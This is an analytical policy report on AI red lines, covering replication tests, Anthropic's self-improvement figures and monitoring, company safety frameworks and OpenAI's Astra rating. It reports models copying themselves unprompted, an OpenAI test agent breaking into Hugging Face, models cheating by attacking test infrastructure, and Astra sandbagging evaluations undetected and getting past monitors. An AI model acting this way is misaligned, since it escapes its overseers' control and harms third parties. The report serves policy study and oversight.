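The limit on copying and improvement is the most tested of the five red lines. Its wording is stricter than it first appears, and people often leave out parts of it when they repeat it.

Under the Beijing wording, a system crosses the red line if it *could* copy itself, even if it has never tried. This is hard to comply with, because copying a model is largely ordinary computer administration, and an AI agent that can set up software on a server already has many of the necessary skills. A developer could still comply if "able" depends on a system's surroundings as well as its skills, since a model that can't access its own weights can't copy them. But this no longer works once a company publishes the weights, because any user can then give the model access to them.

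The signatories also used "improve itself" broadly, to include creating new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities". A model that trained a more capable successor would therefore fall under the limit, even if it never changed its own weights.

The last part requires both approval and assistance. If an engineer approves a copy and the system then makes it without help, the system has shown the ability that the signatories wanted to rule out. They presumably added "assistance" because a person who has to do part of the work can prevent the copying by refusing. Approval alone gives much weaker protection against a system that would ignore a refusal.

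Later versions of this red line leave out parts of its wording. An article by the World Economic Forum (2025) cites the Beijing statement but gives "unauthorized self-replication" as its example of a red line, which keeps the requirement for human approval but drops the one for human assistance. The introduction to a study of AI researchers' opinions misquotes the sentence, omitting both "be able to" and "and assistance". Even Zeng and colleagues summarise the limit as a ban on self-replication, not on the ability to self-replicate. Developers can satisfy these shorter versions much more easily than the original, though the shorter wording is easier to remember.

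### Tests of self-replication

In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two AI systems had already crossed the red line on self-replication. They had built one agent from Meta's Llama 3.1 and another from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, using versions with about 70 billion parameters. Each agent could run commands on a computer that held its own weights, and the researchers instructed it to replicate. A trial counted as a success if, without human help, the agent had a separate, working copy of itself running at the end. The Llama agent succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen agent in nine.

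A second Fudan study, in March 2025, extended the test to 32 systems, and 11 of them copied themselves. One of the 11 was small enough to run on a personal computer. The researchers also reported cases of a system copying itself without explicit instruction.

The main objection to the Fudan tests is that the researchers made the task easy. They supplied the software that let the model act and a computer that could run the copy, they left the weights where the model could find them, and nobody tried to stop it. An AI system escaping from a developer would need to get past security, find a computer elsewhere, pay for it or break into it, and keep the copy running after people noticed. The tests show that copying is no longer much of an obstacle, but they provide little evidence about these other steps.

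Those dropped words partly determine whether the results show a crossed line. The researchers had told the agents to replicate, so in most trials the copying had human approval. Approved copying does not violate the World Economic Forum's version, but it can violate the full Beijing wording, because the agents received no assistance during the task. A defender of Meta or Alibaba could answer that preparing the computer and the software was assistance. This seems a reasonable reply, since the signatories did not define the word.

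The British government's AI Security Institute tried to cover the missing steps. Its RepliBench test, published in April 2025, divides replication into four stages: obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, installing a copy on other computers, and keeping it running for a long time. The institute wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups and tested five leading models on them. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups when it had ten attempts at each task, and in nine groups on the hardest versions of the tasks.

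The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving quickly. The models could often use rented computers and get past simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up lasting copies of themselves.

Scores on separate stages can overstate or understate a model's ability to replicate itself. If a model had an 80% chance of completing each of four stages, and success at one stage didn't affect the others, it would complete all four only 41% of the time. Real defenders would lower that rate further. But a model that fails an identity check might persuade or pay a person to pass it. Outside testers may also elicit less of a model's ability than a determined user with more time.

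In December 2025 the institute reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. It still thought a replication attempt was unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The models it tested are now at least a year old, so its figures are better read as a minimum than as an estimate for late 2026. By September 2026, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), signed by national leaders, had warned that capable systems had evaded testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. Neither behaviour is self-replication, but both would help a system trying to replicate.

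Chinese researchers also disagreed with one another about where the line was. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models for self-replication and other dangers. It found that some reasoning models had passed an early-warning level for self-replication, but none had crossed its red line. The Fudan team had counted a successful copy under favourable conditions as a crossing. Both groups were in Shanghai and tested leading models, yet they reached opposite conclusions about whether AI had crossed the line. A regulator can learn little from either conclusion without knowing how the group defined a crossing.

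### Has AI begun to improve itself?

The best evidence on the other half of the limit comes from a developer's own work. In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Engadget), up from less than 1% in February.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, chat messages and other documents from July. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated each kind of work on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. At the top of the scale, AI works with no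 human involvement. One level below, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise. Claude did not reach the top level in any of the work Anthropic measured, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

Anthropic has an interest in how these numbers look, and Claude was rating work that involved Claude. It isn't obvious which way this would bias the result, because a high figure makes the product look impressive and a low one makes the company look more in control. The 26% is also a share of work, not of progress, and choosing which model to train next may matter more to progress than a thousand routine experiments.

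The argument that Anthropic has crossed the Beijing line is that Claude is helping to build more capable systems, which is what the signatories meant by improvement. For a quarter of the work, humans now only give instructions and supervise. Supervision is closer to approval than to assistance, so that part of the process has already lost human assistance, one of the two safeguards. And because the limit concerns what a system is able to do, people's continued involvement doesn't settle the matter. They may be involved because Claude needs their help, or only because Anthropic's rules require it, in which case Claude could already do without them.

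The argument against this is that improving a model takes the whole process, and Claude runs only part of it. People at Anthropic still lead or share in the other 74%. They also decide what to train and provide the computers. If only a person can do one of the steps, the process still depends on that person, however much of the rest AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that AI has begun to automate more of the process of building itself, which is a more limited claim than saying it can build itself alone.

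If the red line forbids an act, Anthropic had not crossed it in August 2026, because its employees were approving the work and contributing to it. If it forbids an ability, the published figures are not enough to determine whether Anthropic had crossed it, because they measure how Anthropic divided the work between Claude and its staff. A test of ability would measure how far Claude got without the staff. Under the Beijing and Venice statements, Anthropic would have to show that Claude could not do the work alone, and the 26% figure doesn't show this.

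A person can also approve something without really controlling it, a problem that has troubled negotiators on autonomous weapons. According to IT之家, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August. A monitoring system that checks actions before they happen blocked about 0.002% of them. Other monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of the most urgent go to a human reviewer. Automated filtering may be the only practical way to oversee so much activity, and it may work well. But it means people see a tiny fraction of what the agents do and rely on other AI systems to select that fraction. The word "explicit" in the Beijing statement suggests closer human oversight than this, at least for decisions that lead to a new model.

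A company could also approach this line without triggering any warning. Claude's share of the work could rise from 26% to 60% and then 95% while an employee still approved each training run, and nobody could identify the month when "assistance" ended. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data and let them monitor these measures, which would at least make the trend harder to dispute.

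Pressure for a limit grew that September. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin wrote that incidents and researchers' warnings had brought self-improving AI to the centre of public debate, but thought that competition could make a slowdown unlikely. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". It objected that companies set, measure and judge their own limits, and asked for a common, independently verified threshold. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) called for the limits immediately. Brakel is policy director at the Future of Life Institute, which had also signed the statement.

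The new demand is easier to defend than the Beijing wording in one respect, because it openly allows self-improvement once the risks are under control, but it is harder to enforce without an agreed meaning of "safely". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a coordinated slowdown, and the company says its figures would probably change if one happened. As with Musk and the 2023 pause letter, this is consistent with both sincere concern and not wanting to stop first.

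### What AI researchers think of a limit

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 and asked whether a red line would help. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, often because it would speed up all the others.

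They nevertheless disagreed about red lines. A researcher at a frontier company thought it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following the rules, and others feared that enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. Researchers also pointed out that almost any software tool might count as self-improvement if the definition was loose. For example, a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, can speed up AI training without being dangerous.

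They also worried about timing. A former employee of a frontier company said that a line drawn too early could hold back useful work, while one drawn too late would be useless when people needed it. Another researcher thought AI might pass any threshold set now without much happening, which would make the rule look silly. The replication tests give that prediction some support, since systems were passing simple versions by late 2024 and the main result so far has been more testing.

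Supporters also saw problems, but some researchers valued a rule simple enough to trust. One called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule will sometimes stop harmless work, but a company under pressure can't easily argue its way around it.

Almost all the researchers favoured more transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Five clearly preferred this to fixed thresholds, often before the interviewer had raised it. Anthropic's measurements, published a year after the interviews, are a voluntary form of such reporting. These reports would matter more if companies kept their best research systems to themselves. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear view on this, half expected companies to do so and a fifth expected public release.

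The study is better evidence of researchers' reasons than of how common those reasons are. The team invited 182 people and only 25 accepted, ten of whom came through personal contacts and recommendations. One author did most of the analysis alone, and Claude sorted the transcripts into positions on red lines. The interviewers also defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response" when crossed, which is closer to an alarm than to a prohibition. A researcher could support an alarm and oppose a ban, or think that an alarm would come too late and want a ban instead, so the answers don't directly measure support for the Beijing statement. The interviewers did ask some participants about the Beijing sentence, quoting it in full, but only as an optional last question.

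### Has anyone adopted the Beijing wording?

Official documents had raised concerns about self-replication before the scientists met. In July 2023, companies promised the White House that they would test for it. In October 2023, the G7 governments published a voluntary code that asked developers to consider the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". The EU's AI Act repeats that phrase in a recital, a passage that explains a law without creating duties. The European Parliament approved the Act two days after the Beijing meeting ended, but the wording had been settled long before.

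The matching phrases are good evidence that wording can pass from a voluntary code into a law, though the EU took part in writing both. But the Beijing statement can't have been the source of that wording. The scientists added a prohibition and a burden of proof, and neither appears in the G7 phrase or the recital. Several frontier developers were already testing for autonomous replication under their own policies by the end of 2023, so those tests aren't evidence of the statement's influence either.

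The timing is more consistent with influence in China, where a government-backed standards committee published a framework for AI safety in September 2024, six months after the Beijing meeting. The committee warned that future AI might replicate itself and seek power, both subjects on the scientists' list, but it did not forbid either. These ideas were already circulating widely, so the overlap suggests influence but does not establish it.

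The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, is a stronger case. In July 2025 it published a framework, written with Concordia AI, to help developers of general-purpose models manage severe risks. According to Concordia AI, the framework has red lines and early-warning indicators in seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication, and collusion between systems. Five of these closely match subjects in the Beijing statement. The Venice statement had also included early-warning levels, though the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had proposed warning lines and red lines in a speech two months before Venice.

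The dialogues could plausibly have influenced the framework, because some of the same people worked on both. Researchers from the laboratory signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, and it co-hosted the Shanghai meeting. Scientists' declarations may have most of their effect this way, when participants take an idea back to institutions where they already have influence. The overlap also makes the framework weak evidence that the dialogues changed anyone's mind, since the laboratory may have joined them because it already held these views. A research institute also gives up less by adopting a red line than a company with a product to launch.

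The China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of Chinese institutions, appeared in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, saw it as a sign that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty. The think tank's proposed test was whether concrete commitments would follow at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July.

The association held the conference's first major session devoted to safety, and 22 Chinese companies had by then joined a set of voluntary commitments. But Concordia AI found that the new version of the commitments had dropped earlier references to specific technologies, including AI agents, and did not define the "frontier" risks companies were supposed to prevent. A company could therefore sign it without accepting any limit on self-replication.

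Chinese leaders have since spoken more openly about losing control of AI. President Xi Jinping said in 2026 that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American group that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. In November 2025 China Daily reported a promise that China would "precisely set legal red lines" for AI. The term alone doesn't show that the scientists influenced this promise, because Chinese officials have used "red line" for years in other policies, including a minimum of 120 million hectares of farmland. A Chinese law that required developers to prove that their systems could not copy themselves without human help would be much more specific evidence of the scientists' influence.

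## The Seoul company pledges and what came of them, 2024 to 2026

On 21 May 2024, ten weeks after the scientists met in Beijing, sixteen AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit that followed Bletchley. Each company would decide the level at which a risk became intolerable, publish its decision in a safety framework, and refuse to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Companies had not promised anything so close to a red line before, although each could choose where to draw its own.

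### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the eight commitments. Under the main ones, companies first agree to assess a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They then agree to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and to explain how they chose those thresholds. They also agree to describe the safeguards that will keep risk below the thresholds and what they will do if a model reaches one. They promise to continue only if they judge the remaining risk low enough and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy the model at all.

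Suppose a company decides that a model must not help a beginner make a known nerve agent, and its testers find that a new model can. The company adds filters and tests again, and if the filters keep failing, it has to abandon the model. But the company itself sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the filters, so it has several chances to reach a convenient answer without openly breaking its word.

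The signatories accepted some limits on this freedom. They agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which rules out the vaguest wording. They also agreed to take advice on thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, and to explain what part outsiders play in checking their work. But they could withhold sensitive commercial information, and they could change their approach if they publicly gave their reasons.

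Much of the text came from earlier commitments, including a list of current best practices, from red-teaming to labelling AI-made images, that covers all eight subjects of the 2023 White House commitments. The thresholds with a duty to stop were new, but a few developers already had them as company policy. Anthropic had published the first such framework in September 2023, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues recount in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026). It had worked on the framework with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The governments in Seoul were therefore asking the rest of the industry to copy its most cautious members. That is a sensible use for a declaration, but the pledge can only have changed companies that did not already have such policies.

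Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge but said regulation would have to accompany it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### Who published a framework

The UK government announced that companies would publish their thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in early 2025. Its web page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records additions to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts four later signatories, so some accounts give sixteen companies and others twenty. The four were the chipmaker Nvidia, the American coding company Magic, and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax.

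By December 2025 twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. Ten of these were among the first sixteen signatories, and the other two were Magic and Nvidia. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu in China, Mistral in France, Inflection in the United States, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Of the remaining two, IBM had published a summary of its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

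Zhang and colleagues gave the same figures at a conference in June 2026 and said all eight companies had failed to keep their commitment. They relied on METR's count from December 2025, so a company that published its first framework during 2026 could be missing. Such a framework would be weaker evidence of Seoul's influence, because California had made frameworks compulsory for large frontier developers from January 2026.

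Some of the eight have a partial excuse. The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available, and a company such as IBM could argue that it doesn't build any, though it is then hard to see why it signed. Publishing a document was also the easiest thing the signatories promised to do, and two fifths of them hadn't done it ten months after the deadline.

None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, but that doesn't show that Chinese developers ignore these risks. Zhang and colleagues mention reports that DeepSeek, which did not sign in Seoul, has tested its models for self-replication and hacking without publishing the results. They also cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. Chinese companies may be testing privately, or answering mainly to a government whose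 rules focus on content, but in either case outsiders can't hold them to thresholds they haven't announced.

A company may also publish a framework that leaves out what it promised to include. METR recorded whether each framework contained thresholds for dangerous capabilities and conditions for stopping deployment and development. The table shows its findings as of December 2025.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for stopping deployment | Conditions for stopping development |
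|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

Only six of the twenty signatories had all three. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, wrote mostly about malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs. These are real problems for its customers, but not what the governments in Seoul meant by severe risks.

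### How many frameworks the pledge could have produced

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) confirms that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks before Seoul, so at most nine of the twelve can be a result of the pledge. Magic's is doubtful too, because Magic published it in July 2024 and a copy of the signatories' list from that September doesn't include the company, though it may have known of the pledge.

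For most of the other companies, the timing suggests that the pledge led them to publish. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published frameworks in early February 2025, just before or during the Paris summit, though xAI's was only a draft. Six companies are unlikely to have finished such a document in the same fortnight by chance. The wording also suggests the pledge had an influence. Meta, for example, promised to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold "and cannot be mitigated", which closely follows its Seoul commitment.

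Some of these companies might eventually have written frameworks without a summit, since regulators in Europe and California were moving towards requiring them. In that case, the pledge would have brought publication forward by some months. The count could also understate the summit's effect, because Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement, and may have been preparing for the summit.

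The estimate shrinks if it includes only frameworks with thresholds and conditions for stopping both deployment and development. Six frameworks had all of these, and three of them came before Seoul, so the pledge can account for at most the other three, from Meta, Microsoft and G42. That is still more than can be credited to most earlier AI declarations. It is good evidence that a deadline and a short list of required contents help, though it covers only what companies wrote down.

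### How strong the frameworks are

SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, has assessed the twelve frameworks in more detail. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they give supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

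Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The team also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found among the twelve companies on each criterion.

| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a tolerable level of risk and measuring against it | 17% | 39% |
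| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |

The ceiling weakens companies' possible excuse that nobody yet knows how to do better. That excuse is somewhat plausible for risk analysis, where even the best practices together score only 39%, but much less so for governance. Other industries worked out long ago how to appoint a risk officer or run an internal audit, yet the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

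The frameworks' main fault was vague wording. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, which left them free not to act. Several measured their risks against those of competitors, so companies could all become more dangerous together without breaking their promises. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why. They conclude that the frameworks are more useful for companies' own planning than for outsiders trying to hold them to account.

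The choice and weighting of criteria affect every total, and a score of 34% doesn't mean that Anthropic had dealt with a third of the danger. The team acknowledges that scoring is partly subjective, that it checked for commitments without judging their quality, and that companies may do more or less than they have written. Siméon Campos, one of the assessors, was also the lead author of the risk management scheme behind the criteria, so the standard is partly SaferAI's own. Other experts might reasonably expect less paperwork from an industry this young. But these objections mostly concern the size of the scores, and a commitment worded as "may consider" is hard to enforce however it is scored.

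The Future of Life Institute, using a different method, also gave companies low grades. Its AI Safety Index of December 2025, which covers companies' wider conduct as well as their frameworks, gave no company more than a C+.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic, which had the highest-scoring framework, was also the first company to remove its most demanding commitment. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy said it would pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. The policy did affect at least one launch. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached one of its capability thresholds, so it released the model with better protection against theft of the weights and against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. This took work, but Anthropic could still release the model.

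In February 2026 Anthropic revised the policy and dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that the company cited collective action problems. On this argument, if five developers are about to build equally dangerous models and only one stops, the other four will still create most of the danger. The one that stopped may also lose customers, researchers and influence over the rules to less careful rivals. A pause that would help if everyone joined may therefore do harm if one company pauses alone.

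METR's policy director replied that the change was "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks from AI. The director also worried about the loss of "binary thresholds", which a model has either passed or not. Without them, a company can accept a slightly higher risk with each model, and no single step looks large enough to justify stopping. This is a serious objection because the frameworks were supposed to settle such questions before a company had a finished model and a launch date to meet.

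Anthropic may be right about what pausing alone would achieve. But rivals were already competing in 2023, when the company made the promise, so competition can't by itself explain why the promise made sense then and not in 2026. By 2026, dangerous capabilities were much closer and the commitment was more likely to require sacrifice. That fits the tariff model by Downs and colleagues, in which deeper agreements are harder to sustain. Anthropic openly changed its promise before breaking it, which is better than cheating, but nobody can now rely on the original.

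The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which the companies did not make their duty to stop depend on what competitors did. The companies could revise their "approaches" to meeting the commitments if they explained the changes publicly, which Anthropic did. But a company that no longer promises to stop has arguably changed the commitment itself. A defender could answer that Anthropic may still decide to stop in an extreme case. No signatory or government has a procedure for settling the question, and Anthropic faced no penalty under the pledge.

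### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's written policy retained its commitment to stop, and in August 2026 the company had to apply it. The wording then in force came from the second version of the *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. The company later described the threshold in almost exactly the same words.

The framework covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

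At the High level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development, even if it plans no release. In its table of thresholds, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This condition is weaker than it sounds, because specifying a safeguard can take much less time than building one. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI sets the stricter condition that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. As of 2025, it had not said what a Critical standard would contain, so it would have to write the standard when it needed one.

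The 2025 revision had already loosened the rules. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one. For this exception, the framework requires OpenAI to confirm what the rival has done, judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary from the time, complained that the standard for High-level safeguards was "super vague", so nobody could tell how much assurance would be enough.

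Two events tested the framework in the summer of 2026. First, agents running an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used an unreleased model other than Astra, OpenAI's next major model. OpenAI then found that Astra might be Critical under the framework.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face breach | Paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its latest models for two weeks |
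| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold, along with many other Astra workloads |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
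| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The evidence for the rating was strong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. Astra also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

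### Did OpenAI keep to its framework?

OpenAI paused only the Astra development activities that fell short of its new controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing down until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

On a strict reading, that wasn't enough, because all further development should have stopped if Astra might be Critical on 7 August and OpenAI was still working out its standard. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet rated the model Critical, and that it allowed work to continue only where the stricter controls already applied. By the time it made the rating official, on 1 September, it had specified its safeguards and begun using them. The framework's wording supports this reading well enough that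 OpenAI probably complied with the literal text. The same wording let OpenAI avoid the requirement to "halt" by investigating first and rating the model afterwards, and the large training run restarted four days before the rating.

OpenAI did miss one update it had said it would make. In April 2025 it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but its first Critical model went on sale under the existing framework, which the company itself thought needed to be broader. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still described the update as a plan, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the document. OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May, but this explained how its practices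 fitted Californian and European rules, and OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation.

It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of defence might stop the remaining 8.5%, and OpenAI initially restricted the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, the researchers gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

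But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. When researchers told the model to evade oversight, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI was relying on such monitors as one layer of protection.

The framework sets no threshold for deciding whether a refusal rate of 91.5%, together with these other findings, is good enough. An internal group advises, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing organisation Apollo Research, but the framework gave outsiders no power to stop the release. Researchers have proposed third-party reviews of whether companies follow their own frameworks, and this case shows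 why such reviews would be useful.

The episode is still the best evidence that a safety framework can make a company give something up. OpenAI delayed training, moved work to more secure systems, and used roughly a fifth as much computing power for monitoring as the monitored work itself used. The framework may not have been responsible for all of this. The two-week pause in training followed the Hugging Face breach, an embarrassing incident that would have prompted any company to respond. The threshold led most directly to the extra controls on Astra and the delays for work that didn't meet them. The delay was also short, since the release came 27 days after the first warning.

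The Seoul pledge deserves little credit for OpenAI's framework, because OpenAI had published the first version in December 2023, five months before it signed the pledge. At most, the pledge made it harder for OpenAI to abandon the framework.

### A withheld model

Later in September, OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected a delay. The earlier voluntary commitments had never visibly required a sacrifice like withholding a model that was ready for sale. The sacrifice was smaller than it might have been because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only a few weeks before and could keep selling it.

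It is also unclear which standard the model failed to meet, because the public reports don't connect the decision to any particular provision. OpenAI was keeping a promise if the model had crossed a threshold in the Preparedness Framework without adequate safeguards. But its leaders may simply have disliked the test results, or feared another incident like the one at Hugging Face. In that case they were using their judgement, and might decide differently when a competitor was ahead.

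An unreleased model can also do harm, as one of OpenAI's did when it attacked Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The Seoul commitments cover this stage too, because the companies promised not to develop a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds.

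## Bans, registration and outside testing in law, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's leaders alone decided that GPT-6 Astra was safe enough to sell and that GPT-6.1 Astra was not. The declarations had asked governments to share in such decisions rather than leave them entirely to companies. By December 2026 the European Union had gone furthest in doing so. It bans some uses of AI, requires developers to notify it of their largest models, and can order a model off the market. California, China and, briefly, the US federal government also required developers to file information. In most other places, outsiders can test a model only if its developer agrees.

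### What the EU bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain AI practices, including social scoring that leads to unfair treatment, manipulation likely to cause significant harm, predicting crimes from a person's profile alone, and building face databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

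Because of these exceptions, few of the bans are strict red lines. Schwab and colleagues classed about 90% of the EU's prohibitions as conditional. Hungary's case shows how much a conditional ban can still allow. In March 2025, a month after the bans took effect, its parliament let police use facial recognition against people who committed minor offences, including attending a banned Pride march. Rights groups argued that this broke the Act. The government could reply that police were comparing still photographs after the event, which the Act restricts but does not prohibit.

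The bans applied for eighteen months before the EU's central enforcement began. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the starting date as 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office handles systems whose supplier also made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most of the rest, and the Commission warned that enforcement would depend on governments giving those authorities enough resources.

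The ban on social scoring is the one most likely to have been influenced by a declaration. The Universal Guidelines of October 2018 opposed general-purpose government scores for citizens. Two months later, the EU's expert group on AI listed mass citizen scoring as a critical concern in its draft ethics guidelines, and in 2019 it recommended a ban. The Commission proposed one in 2021. The timing is consistent with the Universal Guidelines having had an influence, but campaigners and officials had all been reading about China's plans for a social credit system, and could have come to oppose social scoring independently.

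The AI Act's newest ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It prohibits supplying or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A companion clause covers child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

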